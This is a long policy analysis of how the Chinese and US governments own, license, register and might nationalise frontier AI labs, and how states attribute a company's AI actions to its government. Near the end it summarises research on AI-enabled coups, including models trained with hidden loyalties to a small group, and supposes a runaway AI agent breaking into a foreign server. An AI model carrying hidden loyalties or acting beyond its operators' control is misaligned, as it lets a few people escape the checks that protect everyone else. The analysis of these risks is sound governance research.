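DeepSeek's second funding round closed in October at 105.5 billion yuan. State-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied about 27% of the money, roughly thirty times what the state fund had paid in June, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. None of them got votes, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and some other state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Liang Wenfeng still owns about 67% of the company, according to an estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). He also controls the partnership through which the new investors hold another 17%, which probably gives him about 85% of the votes.

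The state's investment therefore grew enormously, while its voting power hardly changed. DeepSeek's planned listing may give officials a better opportunity to steer the company. DeepSeek aims to list in Shanghai early next year and has hired the state-owned bank Citic Securities as adviser, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Chinese regulators can demand a lot from a company that is trying to list. In November 2020 they halted the listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

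Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has taken state money in a more conventional way. China Mobile and Tsinghua Capital joined its $2 billion round in May 2026, led by the investment arm of the delivery company Meituan, according to *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026). In July a vehicle of the national social security fund became a shareholder, as company records cited in 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) show. The state AI fund was reportedly a main investor in a further $3.5 billion round that month, according to 서울신문's *'키미 K3 흥행' 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026).

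WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to government bodies. That is far more than the state fund's share of DeepSeek, but those bodies may not want the same things from a lab or vote together.

The Chinese state is not very open about where its money goes. At a press conference in October, an industry ministry official said the 60 billion yuan AI fund had backed a number of good projects but did not name them or give amounts, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). Foreign governments therefore often have to work out the state's holdings from company registers and leaks.

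### Exit

The state has much more power over owners who want to leave. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The company had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and then the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, led a security review. The authorities also barred the founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 they ordered the companies to unwind the sale.

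Registering in Singapore did not protect Manus, largely because the Chinese authorities could still reach its founders. The party-state's power over ownership is strong but clumsy, because an order to unwind a sale can return shares and money but can do little about code the buyer has already read.

Beijing has since been turning this improvised veto into rules. State Council provisions on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), they extend existing technology export law to transfers made as part of an investment abroad. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

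Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The ban would cover models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or public order. It would also cover powerful tools for writing malicious code and advanced agents for military or other highly sensitive systems, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

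Licensing would apply to the weights, source code and training methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. No released Chinese model has crossed this line, and the largest are at about a fifth of it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models already do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
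- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking body, which leaves officials a lot of room to decide which models count.

Under the proposed export controls, a Chinese company could keep serving foreign customers over the internet without a licence, according to commerce ministry answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public. New open-source releases and models that a company runs on its own cloud abroad would get automatic licences, and the ministry says these exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company files.

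Colville asks whether automatic licensing will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. It could easily start as paperwork and become a means of control. A lab would have to tell the government before it published the weights of a large model, and officials could then stop the release by delaying or refusing the licence. The US government has no comparable legal power over releases.

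The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but one part has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies, including those already under way. The duty also covers foreign takeovers, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk interprets this as an attempt to write the Manus decision into the rules, so that a company could no longer leave Beijing's jurisdiction by moving its legal home.

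The commerce ministry says the export controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, published by the state-run Global Times, gives a more competitive reason. It argues that American limits on investment in China led some US funds to make Chinese companies relocate, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. Beijing has also used the export-control catalogue defensively before. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business.

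The draft has obvious weaknesses. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The exemption for public technology gives labs a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. A lab can also design its next model to stay just under two trillion parameters.

### Permission to operate

The Chinese state controls AI releases most firmly through model registration. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The technical standard for the assessment requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making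 its model avoid everything that sounds political.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so registration seems to restrict content more than it slows the industry.

These rules also affect training, since labs have to filter their data and teach their models what to refuse. A Chinese lab that fails to train the required refusals cannot open its service to the public, whereas in the United States the D.C. Circuit treated trained refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier from military contracts.

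Registration does not apply to research, or to services that the Chinese public cannot use. A lab can train any model and put its weights on a foreign website without registering it. The October draft would close part of that gap.

The regulator can also shut down a running service. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Any AI company with a popular app in China faces the same risk, though such an order would not affect copies of the company's open weights abroad.

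### Chips, customers and plans

The state can help labs get computing power, but it cannot yet give them enough of the best chips. State-owned telecoms companies run large data centres, and cities subsidise access to computing. Shanghai, for example, announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in 2025. China Mobile and China Telecom now hold non-voting shares in DeepSeek and are also potential suppliers to it. Supplying DeepSeek may give them more influence than their shares do.

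Officials have also tried to influence which chips the labs use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Problems with Chinese chips can limit this influence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the company went back to Nvidia after repeated technical problems. In October 2026 it still relied on Nvidia for its most complex training, though it was working with Huawei to move more of the work to Chinese chips.

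Government purchasing is a gentler tool. Since January 2026, agencies comparing bids have treated Chinese-made products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when foreign products are also competing. This mainly helps makers of chips and servers. Chinese AI labs gain more from the government's demand for their services, which the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is meant to increase. The plan's target is for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

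The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, extends AI Plus across the economy. The party's proposals for the plan urged "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies such as chips. Ministries turn such goals into projects that companies compete for. Seven ministries recently announced an open competition for 24 projects in six fields, including AI, humanoid robots and computing power. They plan to judge entrants on technical ability and commercial prospects, not on size or patents.

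These plans give companies good reasons to build what the state wants, but no lab has to take part. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that makes its models more intelligent, which is quite different from putting AI into factories and home appliances. The government has let him continue, presumably because a strong Chinese lab serves its larger aim of self-reliance whatever the lab chooses to research.

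### Evidence on results and military ties

The best evidence on state investment comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2024), which compares the investments of government and private venture funds in China between 2000 and 2023. It covers about 9,600 AI firms that government funds had backed. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose firms that looked weaker at the time, but those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to follow government funds into firms, which suggests that they treat the state's choice as a signal.

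This is fairly encouraging for Chinese industrial policy, but the state's money may not have caused the growth. Local officials who invest in a firm can also help it with land, contracts and permits, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that help from the effect of the money. The data also end in 2023, before the state put much money into labs like DeepSeek. They cover thousands of small investments, so the findings may not apply to the state's influence over a handful of frontier labs with rich founders.

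There is firmer evidence that government contracts affect what companies build. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese facial recognition firms that sold to the police in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. Firms whose contracts gave them access to much more surveillance video went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms whose contracts gave them less. But facial recognition depends heavily on footage that the police hold, and language models probably gain much less from government data.

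*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used public purchasing records to examine 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military and state defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. Only 22 of the 273 were on American sanctions or export control lists.

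*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) repeated the exercise with a larger set of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. The top suppliers were state-owned defence companies and research institutes. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies with no declared state ownership.

Private AI companies routinely supply China's military. The procurement records do not show that the state compelled any of them, and selling to the armed forces is also normal business in the United States. The records omit classified purchases, and most of the suppliers are small firms that do not train frontier models. The studies are therefore better evidence about the Chinese AI industry as a whole than about DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose own links to the state are the subject of American accusations.

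### Does compulsion drive talent away?

The main argument against steering this hard is that the people China needs most can avoid it. A founder who watched the Manus case may set up abroad from the first day and keep the whole team there. Investors may pay less for a start-up that cannot sell itself to an American buyer. Researchers working abroad may hesitate to come home if they think officials could later stop them from leaving. These researchers matter a great deal because some go on to found companies in China, as Yang Zhilin did with Moonshot in 2023 after working at Meta AI and Google Brain.

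Evidence from 2026 gives this argument only modest support. Strong investor demand let DeepSeek raise about twice its original target in its second round, which took place after the Manus order. The researchers DeepSeek lost earlier went to other Chinese companies, where pay for top staff has risen quickly. The labs also depend less than they used to on researchers returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

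None of this would show the founders who quietly chose Singapore or California instead, and a few months is too short to see a change in where people build their careers. Small companies are probably more likely to leave than frontier labs. A company that builds applications on other people's models can move fairly easily, and its customers may already be abroad. A frontier lab needs billions of yuan and a large staff, which China can supply and which are harder to move. The state can therefore probably be rather harsh with its leading labs before they leave, but it may lose start-ups like Manus before it recognizes their importance.

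### Who holds the seven rights in China

The table shows the position in early December 2026 and marks the powers that depend on the October draft, which was not yet final.

| Decision right | Who holds it now | What the state can do | Where its influence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Founders, technology companies and a growing number of state investors | Invest, or reverse a sale to a foreign buyer | Liang controls DeepSeek, and most state investors there have no votes |
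| Directing training | Company managers | Set content rules, fund its priorities and press labs to use Chinese chips | Labs choose their own research, and DeepSeek still needs Nvidia chips |
| Holding the weights | The lab, plus anyone who has downloaded open weights | Require registration of transfers abroad now, and licences under the draft | It cannot recall published weights |
| Releasing | The lab, with a state veto over services for the Chinese public | Refuse registration, and see large open-weight releases in advance under the draft | Registration does not cover services closed to the Chinese public |
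| Granting access | The lab | Restrict, under the draft, the installation of large models on foreign customers' machines | Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet without a licence |
| Setting permitted uses | The state for politics and security, the company for the rest | Enforce content rules on services in China | Anyone running open weights abroad can ignore them |
| Shutting down | The lab or the state for services in China | Order app stores to remove an app | Copies abroad keep running |

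## How company-led, state-led and joint AI projects compare

Neither the American nor the Chinese government runs a frontier lab, but some people want Washington to run one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something similar that June in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs could work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with cloud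 companies and the government, so the government would not have to own them.

His forecast could still come true, but by December 2026 the labs had not merged, although they were sharing models with the government before release. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, disputes that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can both recover their costs. The government could also protect its security interests through contracts. The note's best guess, described as very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good.

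### Speed and money

A government could give one project far more compute than any company has. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the United States pooled its private AI compute and spent the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak (about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year), the project could finish a training run of about 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and two years ahead of the trend. Even without building power plants faster, pooling the compute would bring progress forward by about a year, because the largest project would have four or five times as much.

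That schedule assumed three years of heavy spending from 2025, so a project launched now would finish later. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, and money can't speed those up much.

The main attraction of a state project is now probably the state's authority to put everyone's chips in one place, rather than its money. The Apollo-sized sum is about what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware, and less than private investors put into American AI in 2025.

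In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to the power that government control would give officials. He argues that competition is how an economy finds out which ideas work, whereas officials who ran or part-owned the labs would have to choose in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He rejects "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings as firmly as outright ownership, and prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

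The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, worries in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government takeover could drive away the people a lab needs. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model, he argues, so a lab depends on the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers, many of them already rich and free to leave. In his hypothetical scenario, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. Staff stop working late, several senior people resign, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

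jhallard's best real example is Meta, which hired top researchers from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026. This suggests that a government could not simply buy a good team, but it is weaker evidence that researchers would refuse to work for a government. jhallard points out that OpenAI attracted excellent people as a non-profit with little money to offer, and a national project might attract some of them for similar reasons.

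If progress is limited mainly by the size of training runs, a state project could gain a year or two. But if it is limited by the judgement of a few dozen people, a badly handled state takeover could lose more time than that.

### Protecting the weights

Security is the weakest part of companies' record. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no lab had reached it. Stopping a leading state requires the fifth level. RAND also found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

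*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" already penetrated every American frontier lab. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that Beijing is stealing model weights, which would give it fuller access to some American models than Washington has. Wiblin's claim is more tentative. It also doesn't follow from the first, since an informer inside a lab might pass on training methods without ever touching the weights.

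Aschenbrenner concludes that only a government project could impose the necessary measures, including strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres. But RAND's finding shows only that labs need government help. Officials could give that help to several companies, or require labs to accept it before training larger models.

Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke serious attacks earlier. If it grew to thousands of staff and many buildings, it could even give attackers more ways in than several smaller labs would. Centralisation would therefore probably do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive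 to steal them.

A joint project would let in more people with divided loyalties. Belfield expects an allied project to be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company-led one.

### Safety

Competition gives labs a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project could use some of its lead over China to slow down and solve safety problems, whereas competing companies would have to coordinate first. Forethought replies that rivals also examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and that regulation could restrain companies that don't. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China.

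The labs seem to doubt they can slow down alone. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Yet on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before any lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block training and releases. The same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

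These requests are fairly good evidence that competition constrains the labs, because companies rarely ask for limits on their own products. The labs may still be acting in their own interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large labs can afford to comply and small ones can't.

A state project would not necessarily be safer than company-led development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares an American national project with lightly regulated companies. It rates the risk of misuse by outsiders as low for the national project and high for the companies, because a central project can control who gets the technology. It rates the risk of people losing control of the AI as high for both. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher both work for an institute that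 wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI, but describes seven features that would make a central project less dangerous:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever the effective compute behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. An urgent channel would copy CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could dissent through a representative who kept their names secret.
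- **Pauses.** Either technical staff or leaders could stop work in an emergency. At set checkpoints the project would continue only after making a positive case that it was safe.
- **A board with legal power.** Congress would authorise technical experts to approve or forbid the training of new models.
- **Audit.** Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.
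- **A geopolitics division.** It would track rivals' progress and prepare for events such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification research.** One team would develop ways to check that countries were keeping to a future agreement.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have over AI development.

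Most of these features would work in private labs too. The voluntary accord of September 2026 already covers audits and board oversight. If Congress could give a government project a board with binding powers, it could probably require one at Anthropic or Google.

### Accountability

Aschenbrenner argues that AI of great military value should be under the same chain of command as nuclear weapons, partly because voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. On the left, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and says that oligarchs should not hold it.

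*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a gentler plan, which would apply only if the two companies fail financially. Investors had not rejected either company by early December 2026. Under the plan, researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, on civil-service pay and overseen by Congress, and local or regional public utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though none is at the frontier.

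The two arguments for nationalisation would lead to very different institutions. Schneier and Sanders want public models that are open and transparent, while Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in guarded facilities. A project secret enough to keep out Chinese spies would also be closed to most of the journalists, academics and voters who are supposed to hold it to account. Congress could still oversee it, but mostly in private.

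Recent government decisions about AI have not been especially accountable either. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that gives the dates, reports that Anthropic blocked all users because it could not check their citizenship. The company says it was given about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons.

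The episode also shows that officials can take a frontier model offline within hours without owning any part of the company. They lacked an agreed procedure for deciding when to do it, and nationalising the company would not by itself create one.

### Seizing power at home

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could help a small group take over a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection. A head of state might deploy AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a lab might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later relies on. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

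The second and third routes are open to company executives as well as to politicians. Aschenbrenner therefore fears private labs more than the government. He notes that their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that old institutions and norms prevent this, including generals who refuse illegal orders.

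Forethought worries more about a single project than about several competing ones. A single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, little reason to share its best systems, and fewer outside experts able to find a hidden loyalty in its AI. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several labs. Rules requiring the project to sell access widely and stay out of politics could reduce these dangers, but competition is harder to remove than rules, which the researchers doubt would hold once the project had enormous power.

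The disagreement is largely about whether a coup would still need the military's cooperation. If a government needs thousands of people to carry out an illegal order, the long-established institutions Aschenbrenner points to offer real protection, and a project under Congress and the courts may well be safer than a company under its founder. That protection is much weaker if AI can carry out the order, and it then matters more that another group has equally capable AI. Nobody has yet attempted a coup with AI in place of soldiers, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

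These arguments apply differently to China, where one party already controls the army and the courts. A state-run project there would remove a smaller check on power, that of founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who still choose what their labs research.

### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He leaves China out because he thinks a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable for a technology with so many military uses. He ranks the alternatives from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

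| Criterion | What it requires | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process and share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot get the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Developers deploy it only after rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Developers do not race and cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or violence | 2 | 3 | 1 |
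| Not prone to misuse | Its controllers do not use it against others' rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the ranks gives the allied project 10 points and the other two 16 each, where lower is better. This overstates the allied project's advantage, because feasibility counts as only one of seven criteria even though the other benefits depend on the project starting. The ranks also do not show how large the differences are. Belfield presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

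Belfield compares his proposal to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid at three levels and received technology, contracts and aircraft according to their level. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending. Allies would have some bargaining power in an AI project because the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity. They could threaten to build their own project, but Belfield doubts that East Asian allies who depend on American protection would risk it.

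Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a different template, Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would make the daily decisions, and other countries would have real influence over only a few. This is probably easier to negotiate than Belfield's version. But Belfield expects an allied project to be safe and hard to misuse largely because it would have several decision-makers, so leaving nearly everything to Washington would lose some of that benefit. The satellite comparison also stops fitting once members hold the weights, because a country that left an AI project could keep its copy of the model, whereas a country that left Intelsat lost its say over the satellites.

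### Partial control

Most proposals for soft nationalisation are meant to provide some of the security and oversight of a state project while keeping several labs in business. The mildest would make companies report large training runs. Others would station officials inside labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or require approval before a lab trains a model, releases it or accepts certain customers. Under the strongest, the government would appoint directors and executives while private owners kept their shares, as happened at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

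Some of this may soon reach Congress. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts, according to Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters. That right would be a clear improvement on a 90-minute warning. A House bill would let the homeland security secretary order an AI product shut down. Amodei's proposals include placing evaluators inside the labs.

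Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government holding shares in a lab may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. Inspection does not have this drawback. Kalash would put any public stake in a separate fund with limited votes and no power over model outputs. This would protect the labs' independence but give the government almost no control, so the stake would do little for security or safety.

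A partial arrangement could also make responsibility harder to trace. If an inspector approved a model that later caused harm, the company and the government could each blame the other.

### Evidence and analogy

| Claim | Evidence so far | What rests on analogy or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A state project would train larger models sooner | Berg and Ho's estimate from chip sales and planned power plants | That officials could merge rival labs as smoothly as the Manhattan Project and Apollo pooled resources |
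| Government coercion would drive researchers away | Meta's failure to buy its way back to the frontier, which is indirect | jhallard's scenario, since no government has taken over a frontier lab |
| Companies cannot protect weights from a hostile state alone | RAND's finding on government help, and no lab at its third security level in 2024 | That one project would protect them better than several labs with state help |
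| Competition makes labs less careful | The labs' own requests for binding limits in November 2026 | That a national project racing China would be more careful |
| Government control is more accountable | Mixed: elections and courts exist, but the June 2026 directive came with little explanation | Comparisons with national laboratories and nuclear command |
| A single project makes a seizure of power easier | No direct evidence | The history of coups and forecasts of AI that can replace soldiers and officials |
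| An allied project would be safer and more peaceful | No direct evidence | Belfield's rankings, the F-35 and Intelsat |
| Governments can control labs without owning them | Officials got two models taken offline in June 2026 | That inspection and licensing from nuclear power would suit AI |

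## How governments judge whether a foreign AI company acts for its state

From abroad, an inspector inside a lab, a state shareholding without votes and a secret review framework can look much the same. Any of them might mean that officials run the company, or that they hardly touch it. Attribution means judging whether a state is behind what a company or its AI did. Poor attribution could turn a company's act into a dispute between governments in five steps:

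1. A company does something that affects another country. It might copy a foreign rival's model, or lose control of an AI agent that breaks into a server.
2. The affected government sees the damage but cannot see who made the decision.
3. It assumes that the company's state did.
4. It responds against that state, or against all of that state's companies.
5. The other government sees an attack on its industry. It protects its labs and works more closely with them, which gives the rival better grounds for suspicion next time.

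Officials can easily make the assumption in step 3. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that policymakers tend to see other governments as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. They know how confused their own decision-making was, but see only the results of a rival's. Chinese and American laws also give grounds for suspicion. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. American officials have used a surveillance law passed by Congress in 2008 to compel internet companies to hand over foreigners' messages.

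The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a similar loop. As labs warn more loudly that their models could cause catastrophes, the case for keeping the technology from China gets stronger, and Beijing has more reason to conclude that the labs belong to an American national security project. The essay predicts that this will lead both governments to bring their labs closer to the state.

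### The security dilemma

This is a version of the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state arms for its own safety, other states feel less safe and arm too, and everyone may end up worse off although nobody wanted a fight. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

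AI that finds software flaws is an almost perfect example of a technology whose offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. Anthropic presents its Mythos model as a defensive tool, and its partners have used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. But anyone who knows about a flaw can fix it or exploit it, and a foreign government cannot tell from the model which its owner will do. It is still unclear whether AI makes attack easier than defence overall.

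In the classic security dilemma, a government takes a step that alarms its rival. With AI, a company can take such a step for commercial reasons, which may draw its government into a dispute over a decision the government did not make.

The theory also assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If a government is trying to dominate its rival, the rival's fear is justified, and better attribution would not remove it.

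### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign lab acts for its state. It then learns that the lab's engineers work inside that state's intelligence agency. The government expects to see this 80% of the time if a lab acts for its state, and 20% of the time if it does not.

Out of 1,000 such labs, 300 would act for their state, and 240 of those would have engineers inside the agency. Of the 700 that would not act for their state, 140 would also have engineers there. Finding engineers inside the agency should therefore raise the government's estimate that a lab acts for its state from 30% to 63% (240 of 380).

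Suppose the lab sues its own government over a contract. The rival thinks there is a 10% chance of such a lawsuit if the lab acts for its state and a 50% chance if it does not. Its estimate that the lab acts for its state falls from 63% to 26%, slightly below its estimate before any of this evidence. A rival that suspects the lawsuit is staged would think it equally likely either way and stay at 63%. Two governments can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, because they start with different beliefs about how the other country works.

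The rival's response also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If ignoring a real state operation would harm it four times as much as punishing an innocent state, it would do better on average to respond whenever the chance of state involvement is above 20%. It should then respond at 63%, at 26%, and at the 30% it estimated before it learned anything. A fourfold difference is plausible when the target is a power grid, but probably not when it is a public website.

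The rival's estimate is also about the lab in general. A lab can work for an intelligence agency and still lose control of an agent that has nothing to do with that work, so evidence about the relationship may be of little help in judging a particular incident.

### What the law counts as a state's act

Under international law, the question is whether a company acted for its state in a particular incident. The main text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept much of them as customary law. Four of the articles matter most for AI companies.

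| Article | An act counts as the state's when | How it could cover a lab's AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ does it, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency | Intelligence officers run the agents themselves |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to use governmental authority does it while acting in that role | A law gives a lab the power to police networks |
| 8 | A person or group does it on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Officials ask a lab to break into a foreign network |
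| 11 | The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own | A president endorses a lab's intrusion afterwards |

The articles do not mention AI. An AI agent has no legal personality, so lawyers would probably treat it as a tool and ask who was operating it. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders, so an intelligence agency would struggle to escape responsibility by saying that its AI agent had gone too far. A state would normally not be responsible for a runaway agent that a private lab was testing for its own purposes.

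Article 8 does not specify how much control is enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" for organised armed groups, meaning that the state helps plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as funding or equipping it. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility and kept the "effective control" test.

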